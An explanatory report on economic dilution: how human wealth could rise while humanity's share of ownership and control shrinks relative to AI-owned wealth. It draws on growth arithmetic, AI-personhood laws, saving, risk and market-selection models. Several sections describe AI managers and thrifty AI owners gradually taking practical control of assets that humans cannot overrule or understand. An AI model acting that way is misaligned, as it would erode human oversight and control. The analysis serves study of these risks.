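# Absolute and Relative Human Wealth in an Economy Where AI-Owned Wealth Grows Faster

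## How human wealth can rise while humanity's share falls

Absolute and relative human wealth are two measures of humanity's economic position in a future where AI systems own assets alongside people. Absolute wealth is how much humans own or can buy, regardless of what others have. Relative wealth, or the human share, is human-owned wealth divided by all wealth. The relative measure is not informative today, because humans own everything and their share is 100%. It would become informative if AI systems kept the returns on their own investments and their holdings grew faster than human ones. People could then become many times richer while their share fell toward zero, without anyone taking anything from them.

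This process is called dilution, a term from company finance. When a company issues new shares to outsiders, an existing shareholder keeps all her shares but owns a smaller percentage of the firm. Here, dilution means that an owner's share falls because others' holdings grow faster, although nothing is taken from the owner. For example, a factory owner is diluted when a rival builds ten more factories next door. Expropriation, by contrast, is the taking of property without its owner's consent or full compensation, as when a government seizes a factory.

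### A worked example

Suppose humans start with 95% of all wealth and AI systems with 5%. Human wealth grows 10% a year and AI-owned wealth 30%, both compounded continuously and both net of whatever each side spends. Write H0 and A0 for human-owned and AI-owned wealth at the start. After t years humans own H0·e^(0.10t) and AI systems own A0·e^(0.30t). Dividing human wealth by the sum of the two gives the human share:

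s(t) = 1 / (1 + (A0/H0)·e^(gap·t))

The growth gap in the exponent is the growth rate of AI-owned wealth minus that of human-owned wealth. In the example, the gap is 0.20 a year and A0/H0 is 5/95, or 1/19.

Humans and AIs own equal amounts when the second term in the denominator reaches 1, which requires e^(0.20t) = 19 and happens after about 15 years. The human share falls to 1% when that term reaches 99, after about 38 years. By then human wealth is about 43 times its starting level.

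| Years | Human-owned wealth (start = 1) | AI-owned wealth (start = 1) | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 20 | 72% |
| 20 | 7.4 | 403 | 26% |
| 30 | 20 | 8,103 | 4.5% |
| 40 | 55 | 162,755 | 0.6% |

The path of humanity's share depends only on the starting ratio of human to AI-owned wealth and the gap between their growth rates. If human wealth grows at 10% and AI-owned wealth at 30%, the share follows exactly the same path as it would at 0% and 20%, though in the second case people are no richer after 38 years than at the start. At minus 5% and 15%, the path is the same again, but people end up much poorer. Human wealth and humanity's share therefore have to be tracked separately, because the direction of one can't be inferred from the other.

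The gap in growth rates affects how quickly humanity's share falls far more than AI systems' starting share does. If AI systems began with 0.5% of wealth instead of 5%, the whole decline would come about 12 years later. If the gap were 2 percentage points instead of 20, AI systems would take 147 years to match human wealth, and humanity's share would take 377 years to fall to 1%. If the gap closed after 15 years, humans would keep a little under half of all wealth indefinitely. Their share falls toward zero only if the gap keeps accumulating. The example assumes the gap, but differences in saving, returns or ownership of new firms could each produce one.

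Humans could avoid dilution by indexing, which means holding a slice of every productive asset so that their wealth grows as fast as the whole economy. In the example, total wealth becomes about 4,100 times larger over 38 years, while human wealth becomes 43 times larger. Had humans kept their 95% share, they would be about 4,100 times richer. The difference is not clearly a loss, since total wealth might have grown far less if AI owners had not reinvested their returns.

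### The rich retiree

Being 43 times richer seems like a good outcome. Several writers have described a future like this, in which people stop working and live on their capital, much as well-off pensioners do now.

The economist Robin Hanson worked out one version in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes an economy of "ems", software emulations of particular human brains. Ems outcompete ordinary people for nearly every job, and their economy doubles in size every month or so. People who owned shares, land or other assets when the period began become rich retirees, while those who owned nothing depend on insurance, charity or the state. Hanson expects human wealth to grow very fast but still become a small fraction of total wealth.

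In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion by comparing people with horses. The horse population collapsed after engines took over horses' work, but humans, unlike horses, own capital. Bostrom started from a rough historical split in which about 30% of income goes to owners of capital and the rest to workers. If machines replace workers entirely, capital's share rises to nearly 100% of a vastly larger total, and human income grows enormously even though no one earns wages. Bostrom's conclusion holds only if humans still own the capital. Dilution occurs when humans keep all the capital they had but AI systems own most of the capital created afterward.

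Government redistribution could support people as well as savings. In a podcast conversation with Wiblin, the researcher Carl Shulman points out that governments already redistribute a large part of output, and that public spending in some countries is about half of GDP. If output rises a hundredfold or a thousandfold and these percentages stay the same, people end up hundreds of times richer on average, including those who never owned anything. Shulman says this depends on citizens keeping some influence over the state, or on the people in charge being willing to go on spending some modest portion of wealth on them.

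Pensioners today live among voters who mostly expect to become pensioners themselves. A retired human species holding 1% of wealth would depend on property and tax rules that the holders of the other 99% might have little reason to maintain. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) goes further, arguing that almost any rights for AI systems, including machine-only corporations, lead by a slippery slope to human disempowerment. The growth arithmetic neither supports nor refutes this political prediction. In the example, humans lose none of the wealth they had, but it remains unclear what else they lose by becoming minor owners.

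Even after the forty-threefold increase, people might be able to buy less of some goods. Fixed-supply goods, such as land or the sunlight reaching Earth, are those whose quantity cannot be increased by spending more on them. Positional goods are those whose value to their holder depends on how much others have of them. If richer bidders push up the price of land, a person 43 times richer in money may be able to afford less of it than before.

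### Four shares

"Humanity's share" can mean at least four things, and they need not fall together.

"Human share" here always means the share of wealth that humans own, which is the share in the formula. Humans' share of income is the part of each year's income that they receive as wages, returns on capital or government transfers. A tax can make the two shares differ. If a government took 30% of all income, including AI owners' income, and gave it to people, they would receive at least 30% of income even if they owned only 1% of wealth. Shulman relies on this mechanism to maintain humans' share of income, but says little about their share of ownership.

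Humanity's share of consumption is the fraction of all goods and services used up in a year, rather than invested, that humans use. It could stay high for a long time, because an owner whose wealth grows 30% a year is probably spending very little of it. In the example, when humans own 1% of all wealth, they would still account for about half of all consumption if they spent 5% of their wealth each year and AI owners spent 0.05% of theirs. Someone who looked only at shops and houses would therefore not see how little of the wealth humans own.

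The share of control is the portion of wealth whose use humans actually decide. It can fall even while the other three shares remain at 100%. Ordinary savers already experience a mild form of this when they own stocks through funds whose managers pick the investments and cast the shareholder votes. If AI systems took over that role everywhere, and people still collected the dividends but couldn't judge or replace them, humans would control very little of the wealth they owned, even if they owned all of it.

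In this report, AI-owned wealth means assets whose returns are kept and directed by AI systems rather than human owners, whether in law or in practice. A company managed by an AI is human-owned if its profits go to a human who can dismiss the AI, but it is AI-owned in practice if its legal owner is a human who never receives anything and has no real means of intervening.

### Why wages drop out of the picture

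The ownership share would matter less if people could expect to live on their work, but economic models of full automation mostly imply that work will provide a vanishing share of all income. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes artificial general intelligence, which he defines as the know-how to do any valuable work with enough computing power, or compute. A finite amount of compute can then do any kind of work, and the value of that compute caps the worker's wage. Output grows as compute grows. Labour's share of income is at most the compute needed to replicate all human work, divided by the sum of that amount and all the compute in the economy, and this fraction approaches zero. Wages stay positive, and total wages end up at least as high as before if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. But wages become a negligible share of income, and people's main claim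 on output becomes the capital they own.

*Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, finds the same implication in every canonical model of automation and growth, then looks for an exception. People value some goods, such as concerts, partly because a person provides them. In the essay's toy example, machine-made goods can give a consumer up to ten units of satisfaction and human-made goods only one. Machine-made goods multiply without limit, so another doubling soon adds almost no satisfaction, while human hours stay scarce. Spending therefore shifts toward human-made goods, and labour's share approaches 100%.

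The essay nonetheless concludes that this escape probably fails. Natural beaches and historical artefacts stay scarce, as human hours do. Demand may also never run out in contests such as military spending, where each side's purchases are worth something only relative to the other's. And consumers have limited time. An evening at a human concert takes time from machine entertainment that may be far better, so at some point people might not go even if the tickets were free. The essay describes these arguments as "of varying rigor". But even if labour's share settled at 3% or 4% rather than zero, nearly all the income people could hope for would have to come from what they own or from government transfers.

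### Produced by AI, owned by humans

None of this lowers humanity's share by itself. In Restrepo's model, almost all income goes to whoever owns the compute. If the owners are people, humanity's share is 100% even when labour's share is zero. It would still be 100% if one family owned every data centre on Earth. Such a world might be intolerable because of the inequality among humans, and Restrepo discusses a universal income and public ownership of compute as ways to spread the gains.

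Humanity's share of wealth starts to fall only if some AI systems own assets and keep what those assets earn. AI could "produce most of the world's wealth," as some people forecast, without reducing that share, because a machine can produce something without owning it, as a loom does with cloth.

### Who can own what in December 2026

AI systems cannot own wealth under American law. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) explains that they are not legal persons with rights and duties of their own. Four states have gone further and banned AI personhood by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, in a broader law that also covers animals, inanimate objects and the natural environment. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Fox News reports that Utah's law prohibits courts and government bodies from recognising AI personhood. Tennessee passed its ban in April 2026. According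 to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, the act excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in the state's code.

More such laws may come. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. An Ohio bill is the most explicit about property. According to the legislature's analysis, an AI system could not own, control or hold title to any property, and assets associated with it would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Such a rule would fix the human share of wealth at 100% in law, whatever happened in practice.

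The enacted bans change little for now, since AI systems had no rights to lose. According to an AI Frontiers article, the bans mainly stop judges from creating such rights. But the article also cites the scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who think it could be useful to let advanced AI systems own property and make contracts, because the law can hold an agent to account if it has something to lose. If legislators came to agree, they would first allow AI systems to own wealth as a safety measure.

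AI systems can spend money without owning property. Hoel and Aguirre note that AI systems already make financial transactions and negotiate agreements. When an agent books a flight, it pays with its user's money through an account the user has connected, and the user owns the ticket. The agent gains some control but no ownership. The same is true of an agent that trades shares in its user's brokerage account, however large the account becomes, as long as the user can withdraw the balance and switch the agent off.

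Companies offer a way around the ban on AI personhood, because a company is already a legal person. According to AI Frontiers, the four state laws do not address whether a non-person may run one. John Nay, who heads the firm Norm Ai, argued in 2023 that some states already leave room for an AI agent to run a company alone, since their statutes do not clearly prohibit it. He now wants a legal form designed for this purpose. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" that could hold and sell property, take on debts and go to court at the direction of an AI agent. Both writers have a stake in the plan, because Nay's firm leads the partnership developing it and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.

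The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would separate control from ownership. An AI agent would manage the company, while profits and losses would belong to a single "member", which chooses the agent and must be a human being or one of several ordinary kinds of Delaware entity. The scheme would run for 30 months under a supervising committee, and participants would have to swear that they can terminate their agents. One AI company could not be the member of another, so AI companies could not form a chain of direct ownership. However, a limited liability company could be a member, so the effectiveness of this restriction would depend on who owns or controls that company.

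On paper, humans own every dollar in such a company. Humanity's share could still start to fall there without any change in the law. A member might leave all profits in the business year after year because the AI invests them better than anyone else could, and after a decade might no longer understand the business well enough to replace the AI as manager. The assets would then be AI-owned in practice, but no single date would mark the change, and official ownership statistics would never show it.

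Delaware has not adopted the plan. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, described it on 19 November as a law the state was still considering. On 26 October, James Comer, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

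Argentine President Javier Milei sent the Senate a draft bill in May 2026 that would create a corporate category for businesses operated by AI, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Each of these "non-human corporations" would still need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*. That liability would give the promoter a strong reason to monitor the company's assets. These requirements make the bill more limited than either its supporters or its critics suggest. Experts who spoke to the news agency EFE called it a leap into the void, according to ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026).

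The growth rates in the example are hypothetical, as is the ownership. No large economy is growing at close to 10% a year, let alone 30%. In his conversation with Shulman, Rob Wiblin objects that growth has been flat or declining for fifty years while computers improved enormously. Shulman replies that computers have so far been able to do only a small part of the economy's tasks. Arithmetic became almost free, but the tasks computers couldn't do then limited output. By his estimate, each doubling of computing power has historically produced about a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue, and he expects that fraction to rise to one or more as AI comes to replace whole workers. If he is right about the cause, slow growth so far is weak evidence against a later acceleration, though it is not evidence for one either.

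## Saving, patience and returns on investment

The worked example assumed a growth gap, but in a simple enough economy a gap arises only from differences in saving. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described such an economy in 2014. In it, this year's resources produce next year's, and whoever controls the resources now also controls what they produce. If every owner reinvests everything, all holdings grow at the same rate, and an owner with 1% of the world's resources keeps that share however much the total grows. Shares change only if some owners spend part of what they have. The spenders' share then shrinks until very patient owners hold nearly everything, after which the distribution hardly changes.

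Christiano called this model naive and gave four reasons why it does not fit human history. People have little control over what the next generation will want, so wealth comes to serve new purposes. Owners of capital receive only part of output: someone with 1% of all capital earns about 0.3% of the world's income, because most income is wages. Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes. Owners also die and leave their wealth to managers or heirs whose aims differ somewhat from their own.

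Machine intelligence could remove all four obstacles. An owner could choose the aims of the machines that succeed her. If machines do all the work, an owner of 1% of the capital also owns 1% of the workforce and receives the income that share would have earned in wages. A machine manager that shares its owner's aims exactly could stay in place indefinitely. Christiano also thought machines might win political representation, which would make redistribution away from their values less likely. That last step is the weakest, since AI systems cannot vote today and several American states have banned AI personhood. Christiano considered the argument plausible but far from certain.

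Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect capital holdings to grow in proportion to one another unless policy changes. They also treat autonomous AI like a foreign investor, because a country's residents lose the same income whether it goes abroad or to an AI.

If shares stay fixed by default, a growth gap needs a cause. The wealth of an owner who lives on capital grows at the rate of return minus the fraction of wealth spent each year. Leaving aside wages and government transfers, this gives:

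growth gap = (AI return − human return) + (human spending rate − AI spending rate)

Even if humans and AIs hold identical assets, the group that spends less can grow its wealth faster. Returns can also differ, because some owners take more risk or choose better investments.

### How much spending it takes

Suppose humans and AI systems own the same mix of assets and both earn 20% a year. Humans spend 4% of their wealth each year, and AI systems spend nothing. Human wealth then grows 16% a year and AI-owned wealth 20%. If humans start with 95% of total wealth, their share falls to 50% in about 74 years and to 1% in about 188.

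As before, the rate of return affects how much wealth people end up with, but not this timetable. If everyone earned 5%, people would be about twice as rich after 74 years as at the start. At 20%, they would be about 130,000 times as rich, if returns that high could last that long.

The timetable depends on human spending growing as fast as human wealth. If spending grows more slowly, the outcome is very different. In each row below, humans spend 4% of their wealth in the first year, AI systems spend nothing, and both earn a 20% return.

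| Growth of human spending | Spending after 50 years (start = 1) | Human share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 94% |
| 10% a year | 148 | 92% |
| 15% a year | 1,808 | 79% |
| 16% a year (always 4% of wealth) | 2,981 | 0% |

At a 20% return, people could double their spending every seven years forever and still keep 92% of all wealth. Setting aside 40% of their initial wealth would pay for all that spending, and the other 60% could compound untouched. Saving differences push the human share to zero only if people's spending grows about as fast as their wealth forever, which is a much stricter condition than "humans spend 4%" suggests.

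### Patience

The standard theory of saving suggests that people might meet that condition. It assumes that each person has a rate of time preference, the yearly rate at which she discounts future enjoyment merely because it comes later. If investments return more than this rate, she saves and her consumption rises over time. If they return less, she runs down her wealth.

Frank Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) ends with the conjecture that a society of families that live forever and differ in their time preference would eventually divide into thrifty families living in "bliss" and improvident ones with barely enough to survive. Ramsey assumed a fixed amount of labour, a minimum income for survival, and an income high enough to give a family all the satisfaction it could have, which is what he meant by "bliss".

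Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this for an economy that has stopped changing. If no household's capital can fall below zero, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time, whatever the initial distribution.

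Their proof treats time as continuous. When households act in separate periods, the result can fail, and Mitra and Sorger cite an example in which even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. The result is robust enough to show the direction of patience's effect on wealth, but it does not hold in every model.

Diminishing returns drive the process in these models. As capital accumulates alongside a fixed number of workers, each additional unit earns less. The return falls until it equals the most patient household's rate of time preference. That return is too low for less patient households to keep their capital, so they consume it.

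In an automated economy, the return on capital may not fall as capital accumulates. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality among humans, economist Philip Trammell and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compare capital to hammers: a third hammer adds little when a person has only two hands. Once machines can replace the hands as well, capital can accumulate without its return collapsing. The same reasoning applies to capital owned by AIs.

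If the return stays at 20%, an owner with a time preference of 4% has no reason to run down her wealth. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, which economists call logarithmic utility, her best plan is to spend 4% of her wealth every year, as in the example. Her wealth then grows by 16% a year forever, while her share falls toward zero. Ramsey's improvident families become poor in absolute terms, but under full automation their successors could become poor only relative to more patient owners.

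In a model by Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), some people die in each period and leave their wealth to descendants whose patience is random. Patient people are richer on average, but they never end up with all the wealth, because a patient parent may have an impatient child. Human families resemble this model. An AI owner that keeps the same aims for centuries would be closer to Ramsey's immortal families.

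Human impatience could also slow the growth of AI-owned wealth for a while, by leaving less money to invest. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) studies how long automation depends on savings from human wages. It defines "breakaway" as the point at which income from capital and artificial labour generates enough saving to pay for further automation. Before that point, workers' savings help pay for the machines, so falling wages can undermine the funding for automation. After it, the machine economy can finance its growth even if workers save nothing.

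The timing matters for ownership because people who finance machines can receive a claim on them in return. Edhan and Hellman find that a far-sighted investor may start to reduce reliance on workers' savings while those savings are still useful, because wages will later shrink. The period in which ordinary people's savings are needed to finance machines could therefore end before automation is complete.

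### Risk

The wealth of owners with the same spending habits can grow at different rates if they take different risks. The Kelly rule, from a 1956 result about betting, gives the amount of risk that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a winning bet on heads pays an amount equal to the stake. Betting everything on each toss gives the highest expected winnings, but the first tail wipes out the bettor. If she stakes a fraction f of her wealth each time, her long-run growth rate per toss is

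0.6·ln(1 + f) + 0.4·ln(1 − f)

Long-run growth is highest when f is 20%, at about 2% per toss. Staking 10% gives 1.5%. Staking 40% doubles the expected gain compared with staking 20%, yet wealth shrinks by about 0.2% per toss in the long run, because the losses outweigh the gains when they compound. The Kelly rule is to choose the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. It is the best rule for growth, but not for someone who dislikes large swings in wealth.

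The same reasoning applies to ordinary investments. Suppose shares return 6 percentage points a year more than a safe asset, and their returns typically vary by 20 points from year to year. The Kelly portfolio holds shares worth 150% of the owner's wealth, using borrowed money for the excess, and grows 4.5 points a year faster than the safe asset. A cautious portfolio with half its money in shares grows 2.5 points faster. If AI systems held the Kelly portfolio and humans held the cautious one, AI-owned wealth would grow 2 points a year faster than human wealth, a tenth of the gap in the first worked example.

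Prices in a market depend on what everyone else does, so the odds are not fixed as they are in a coin toss. Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé found a rule similar to the Kelly rule in a model of traders who divide their wealth among assets in fixed proportions. Only one such strategy is sure to keep a positive share of the market in the long run whatever the starting conditions, and it consists of betting in line with one's beliefs about what the assets will pay.

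Trammell and Patel make a similar claim about an automated economy. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same investment opportunities, and at least some people roughly follow the Kelly rule, those people will almost certainly come to own nearly everything. More generally, Trammell and Patel say that the people who will "inherit" the earth are those who start out richest, save the most, invest closest to the Kelly rule, and are most willing and able to commit to continuing to do so.

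Humans would begin with the advantage in starting wealth, since they own everything now. Starting wealth is on the essay's list of advantages partly because large investors can get into private firms that small ones cannot. But if AI-owned wealth keeps growing faster, a head start only delays the point at which it overtakes human wealth. An AI owner might also find it easier to bind itself to a plan. The list does not mention AI owners, and the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected in a comment on the essay that AIs will probably end up owning the capital, reducing humanity's share to roughly zero. His main reason is that human investors will miss new kinds of capital, a problem that does not arise while everyone can buy the same assets.

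Caution should matter less as people grow richer. A person needs a certain amount of safe wealth to be sure of food and shelter, but not 43 times as much when her fortune is 43 times larger. She could set that amount aside and take as much risk with the rest as any AI. An AI owner that starts small and wants to catch up quickly might take too much risk by staking far more than the Kelly rule allows, and most owners that do this will go bust.

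### Skill

An AI might also be a better investor. According to the market selection hypothesis, markets move wealth toward investors who forecast well. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) found that in complete markets, where people can trade on every possible outcome, whether someone keeps a share of consumption in the long run depends only on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs, not on their attitude to risk.

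Their later survey, Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combines the two factors in a "survival index":

survival index = log(discount factor) − error of beliefs

The discount factor is the weight a trader gives to next year's satisfaction compared with this year's, so it is close to 1 for a patient trader. The error is the relative entropy between her beliefs and the true probabilities, a standard measure of how wrong a forecast is. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses her whole share of wealth. If traders have logarithmic utility, the difference between two traders' indexes equals the difference between the growth rates of their wealth.

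Frequent trading can turn a small difference in skill into a large gap in wealth. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening each year and some humans put it at 60%. If they traded once a year against equally patient AI systems with accurate beliefs, they would fall behind by about 2 percentage points a year. If they made the same mistake once a month, they would fall behind by about 24 points a year.

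Patience can make up for inaccurate forecasts. A human with perfect forecasts and a discount factor of 0.96 has an index of about −0.04. An AI that barely discounts the future but makes the 60% mistake every year has an index of about −0.02, so its wealth still grows faster than the human's. If AI-owned wealth outgrew human wealth, that alone would not prove that AI systems understood the economy better.

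Human investors can easily protect themselves by indexing instead of betting against the market. When accurate traders own most of the wealth, prices come close to reflecting the true probabilities, so an investor who accepts those prices no longer loses money through her own forecasts. Indexing removes most of the gap in returns caused by differences in skill, as long as people can buy every important asset.

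Trammell and Patel also expect AI to narrow the gap because, once AI systems make the investment decisions, everyone who spends the same amount on advice will get roughly the same quality. Wealthier investors can still have an advantage if the cost of good advice grows more slowly than the sum invested. Some investors might also have valuable private knowledge early on, though Trammell and Patel expect it to lose its value over time. Among owners who can all buy the same assets, investment skill is therefore a less convincing cause of permanent dilution than saving.

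Blume and Easley show that selection can fail in incomplete markets, where people cannot trade on every outcome. An informed trader may have no way to bet against a mistaken one, who then survives. Overconfident traders may also save more because they expect high returns. Better-informed traders, seeing that prices are too high, may sensibly consume more now and so lose share of total wealth.

Economic growth changes the result again, because the simple survival index assumes that total resources stay within fixed limits. If they grow without limit, the outcome also depends on how quickly an owner's satisfaction levels off as she consumes more. When growth is fast, this can matter more than her patience. Suppose the economy grows 20% a year. Human satisfaction is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, and an AI's is proportional to the square root, which levels off more slowly. By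 Blume and Easley's formula, the AI could discount the future by almost 10 percentage points a year more than humans do and still end up with nearly everything.

### Owners who never have enough

In June 2026 Trammell discussed such owners with Alex Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, on a podcast hosted by Dwarkesh Patel. Patel opened by arguing that, whatever kinds of AI or AI-run firm exist at first, selection will make the fastest-growing ones the most common. He argued that these will probably be ones that save heavily and have an endless demand for something like computing power.

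Trammell made an economic argument about two equally rich, rational people. One soon has all the machine-made goods she can use, while the other always wants more, perhaps to explore the universe. He argued that the second will save more and eventually hold most of the wealth. His argument applies to humans as well as AI systems. Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg could take his fortune out of Meta and spend it, but mostly leaves it there to build more data centres.

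Imas thought such tastes were unusual. He argued that people mostly accumulate wealth within a community whose admiration they want, and that they turn to status once they have enough comforts. He noted that the great industrialists of the past built libraries and that all of them eventually died. He added that if people in general had enough capital, its return would fall and the rich would have less reason to invest. Trammell agreed, however, that a single person who kept wanting more robots, a "greedy titan of industry" in Patel's phrase, could hold up the robots' value.

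Imas conceded that Patel's story was right for anyone who wants accumulation for its own sake. When Patel and Trammell argued that a few exceptions might be enough, he said, "I have nothing to say about that." Trammell replied that such people have always existed, but that what he called dissipation shocks, in which heirs squander a fortune or a foundation spends it, have kept them from taking over the economy. He added that people can have reasons to accumulate wealth without loving money. Political and religious movements compete for influence, and a utilitarian might want unlimited wealth to create ever more happy beings.

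The arithmetic supports Trammell's claim that a few owners could come to dominate, though not quickly. Suppose an owner with 0.1% of all wealth spends nothing, while everyone else earns the same return but spends 4% of their wealth each year. That owner would hold half of all wealth after about 173 years. Losing half the fortune once every 17 years would cancel the advantage. Dominance therefore depends on whether an owner can go for generations without a divorce, a foolish heir, a lost lawsuit or a decision to spend the fortune or give it away. No human owners have done this on the scale required, but their record is little evidence about owners that do not die.

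Dissipation also does less to protect humanity's share of wealth than it does to limit family fortunes. When a rich man leaves his money to six children, each inherits only part of his fortune, but humanity's total wealth stays the same. Gifts to other people don't reduce that total either, unless the recipients consume them. Similarly, when an AI gives half its assets to a newly created AI, the total owned by AIs doesn't change.

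Imas's observation that most people's wants are limited could even favour humans. Trammell's contented person saves less because she plans sensibly and sees little use for future wealth. Real people might instead reach a level of spending they are happy with and leave the rest invested, which the table above shows would keep their share of wealth close to its starting level. Satisfied people lose their share only if they use up the money anyway.

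### Would AI owners really save more?

No AI system has yet saved on its own account, so nobody has evidence of how much AI owners would save. An AI doesn't need food, houses or holidays, but it might have goals that use up enormous resources. It could run vast simulations for their own sake, prove theorems nobody will pay for, or support billions of digital minds that produce nothing it can sell. If AI systems spent 6% of their wealth a year on such projects and humans spent 4% of theirs, the AI systems' share of total wealth would fall from 5% to 1% in about 83 years.

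The average would not stay at 6%, though, if AI owners differed in how much they spend. Suppose half of AI-owned wealth belongs to systems that spend 10% of their wealth a year and half to systems that spend nothing, all earning the same return. After 50 years the spenders hold less than 1% of AI-owned wealth, and the average spending rate has fallen from 5% to under 0.1%. Patel's selection argument therefore requires only that a few AI systems are thrifty and stay that way.

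The same process works among human owners. In the example where everyone earns 20%, humans spend 4% of their wealth and AI systems spend nothing, the human share falls toward zero. If just 1% of human wealth sits in trusts that reinvest everything, the share instead levels off at about 16%, nearly all of it in those trusts. Over a long enough period, humanity's share depends on the thriftiest human owners rather than on typical ones.

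Some ways of keeping wealth invested across generations already exist. Trammell and Patel expect more families to use trusts that stop heirs from spending an inheritance quickly, because an heir who wastes a fortune in an automated economy could not earn it back by working. They also expect charitable foundations to grow. American law generally requires foundations to pay out at least 5% of their assets a year, which they say will be close to meaningless when returns are many times higher. But a foundation that paid out 5% a year would still lose half its size about every 14 years relative to an owner that earned the same return and paid out nothing.

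People may also start saving more before AI systems own anything. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect AI to replace all human labour and expect control over it to go to whoever is richest at the time. Each household saves more to get ahead of the others. If control is proportional to wealth, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Because all households do this, they give up consumption without gaining on one another, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The extra saving would still increase their wealth relative to that of AI owners, unless the AI owners responded by saving more too.

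Humans could keep their share of wealth by holding it in trusts that reinvest as much as the thriftiest AI owners do, but their ownership might be only nominal. A trust that reinvests everything for centuries, under an AI manager that the beneficiaries can neither overrule nor understand, would be AI-owned in practice. To remain human-owned, it would have to let people withdraw money or dismiss the manager, and any heir with that power could also spend the fortune.

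## New firms, new assets and the decline of landed wealth

The arguments about saving and skill assume that people and AI systems can buy the same assets. Jan Kulveit drops this assumption and objects that human investors will miss new kinds of capital. He credited the argument to the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who wrote in January 2025 that owning all the capital at the start would not keep humans in charge of an automated economy.

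Millidge cites Europe's landed aristocracy as a precedent. Just before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most productive wealth and ran the governments. They were also best able to afford the large investments that canals, railways and factories needed. Yet within one or two centuries they had become a minor economic force, in many countries without violence.

### How value leaks to newcomers

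Millidge writes that before industrialisation, capital was mostly farmland, whose yield was modest and predictable. Factories and railways were riskier, but they earned far more and their owners could keep building new ones, so someone who began with one small mill could become richer than a duke. In an AI economy, the valuable assets might be computing power, AI systems or things nobody has thought of yet. Owning today's houses, land and shares would not automatically give people a claim on these assets.

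Millidge doubts that people could fully escape this problem by indexing. In an economic revolution, most growth comes from a few sectors, and often from firms that did not exist before. A fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, mainly holds firms that have already succeeded. No fund holds every start-up, even in Silicon Valley. A worker's pension fund may own part of a venture capital fund that owns parts of some start-ups, but each intermediary takes a fee. Some of the best new firms need little outside money, so they never have to sell investors more than a small stake.

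Even when newcomers need capital, its owners cannot charge them everything it is worth. Millidge draws on the theory of monopoly, in which a monopolist captures all the gains from trade only by knowing the most that each customer would pay and charging exactly that. Feudal landlords came close, because they knew what a field would yield and one tenant could farm it about as well as another. A landlord who leased a site for a factory did not know what it was worth to the manufacturer, and competition from other landlords held the rent down, so the manufacturer kept the difference. Millidge expects AI agents to collect similar margins and reinvest them, even if humans own all the capital at first.

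He also argues that people will lose control of companies faster than they lose ownership. Shareholders who own a little of everything follow no single company closely, and each company's managers know far more about it than they do. AI managers would widen that gap in knowledge.

Millidge expects humanity's share of wealth to shrink over decades or centuries, without making people poor. He would forbid AI systems that pursue long-term goals of their own to prevent this decline.

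### How large the leak has to be

Millidge argues that existing owners' share of a growing economy will eventually dwindle to nothing unless they capture all of the new value, because even a 1% leak compounds. This is true in the limit, but if the leak is small, the decline may be too slow to matter.

Suppose humans own everything and the economy doubles. With no leak, all the new wealth would go to humans. If newcomers instead keep a fraction L of it, the human share falls to 1 − L/2. Suppose the same thing happens to whatever humans still own at every later doubling. After n doublings:

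human share = (1 − L/2)^n

human wealth = (2 − L)^n times its starting level

| Leak to newcomers | Human share after 10 doublings | Human wealth after 10 doublings (start = 1) | Doublings until the share halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 974 | 138 |
| 10% | 60% | 613 | 13.5 |
| 25% | 26% | 269 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 6% | 58 | 2.4 |

With a 1% leak, the human share of wealth falls by only 0.5% each time the economy doubles, so it takes about 138 doublings to halve. By then the economy would be about 3 × 10^41 times its original size. The economy in the first worked example doubles only 12 times in 38 years, after which a 1% leak would leave humans with 94% of all wealth. If newcomers reinvest their gains continuously instead of waiting for each doubling to finish, the share halves sooner, after 100 doublings.

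A 50% leak, however, reduces the human share to 6% after ten doublings. Millidge thinks existing owners have historically captured less than half of new value, and his conclusion depends much more on this guess than on the math of compounding.

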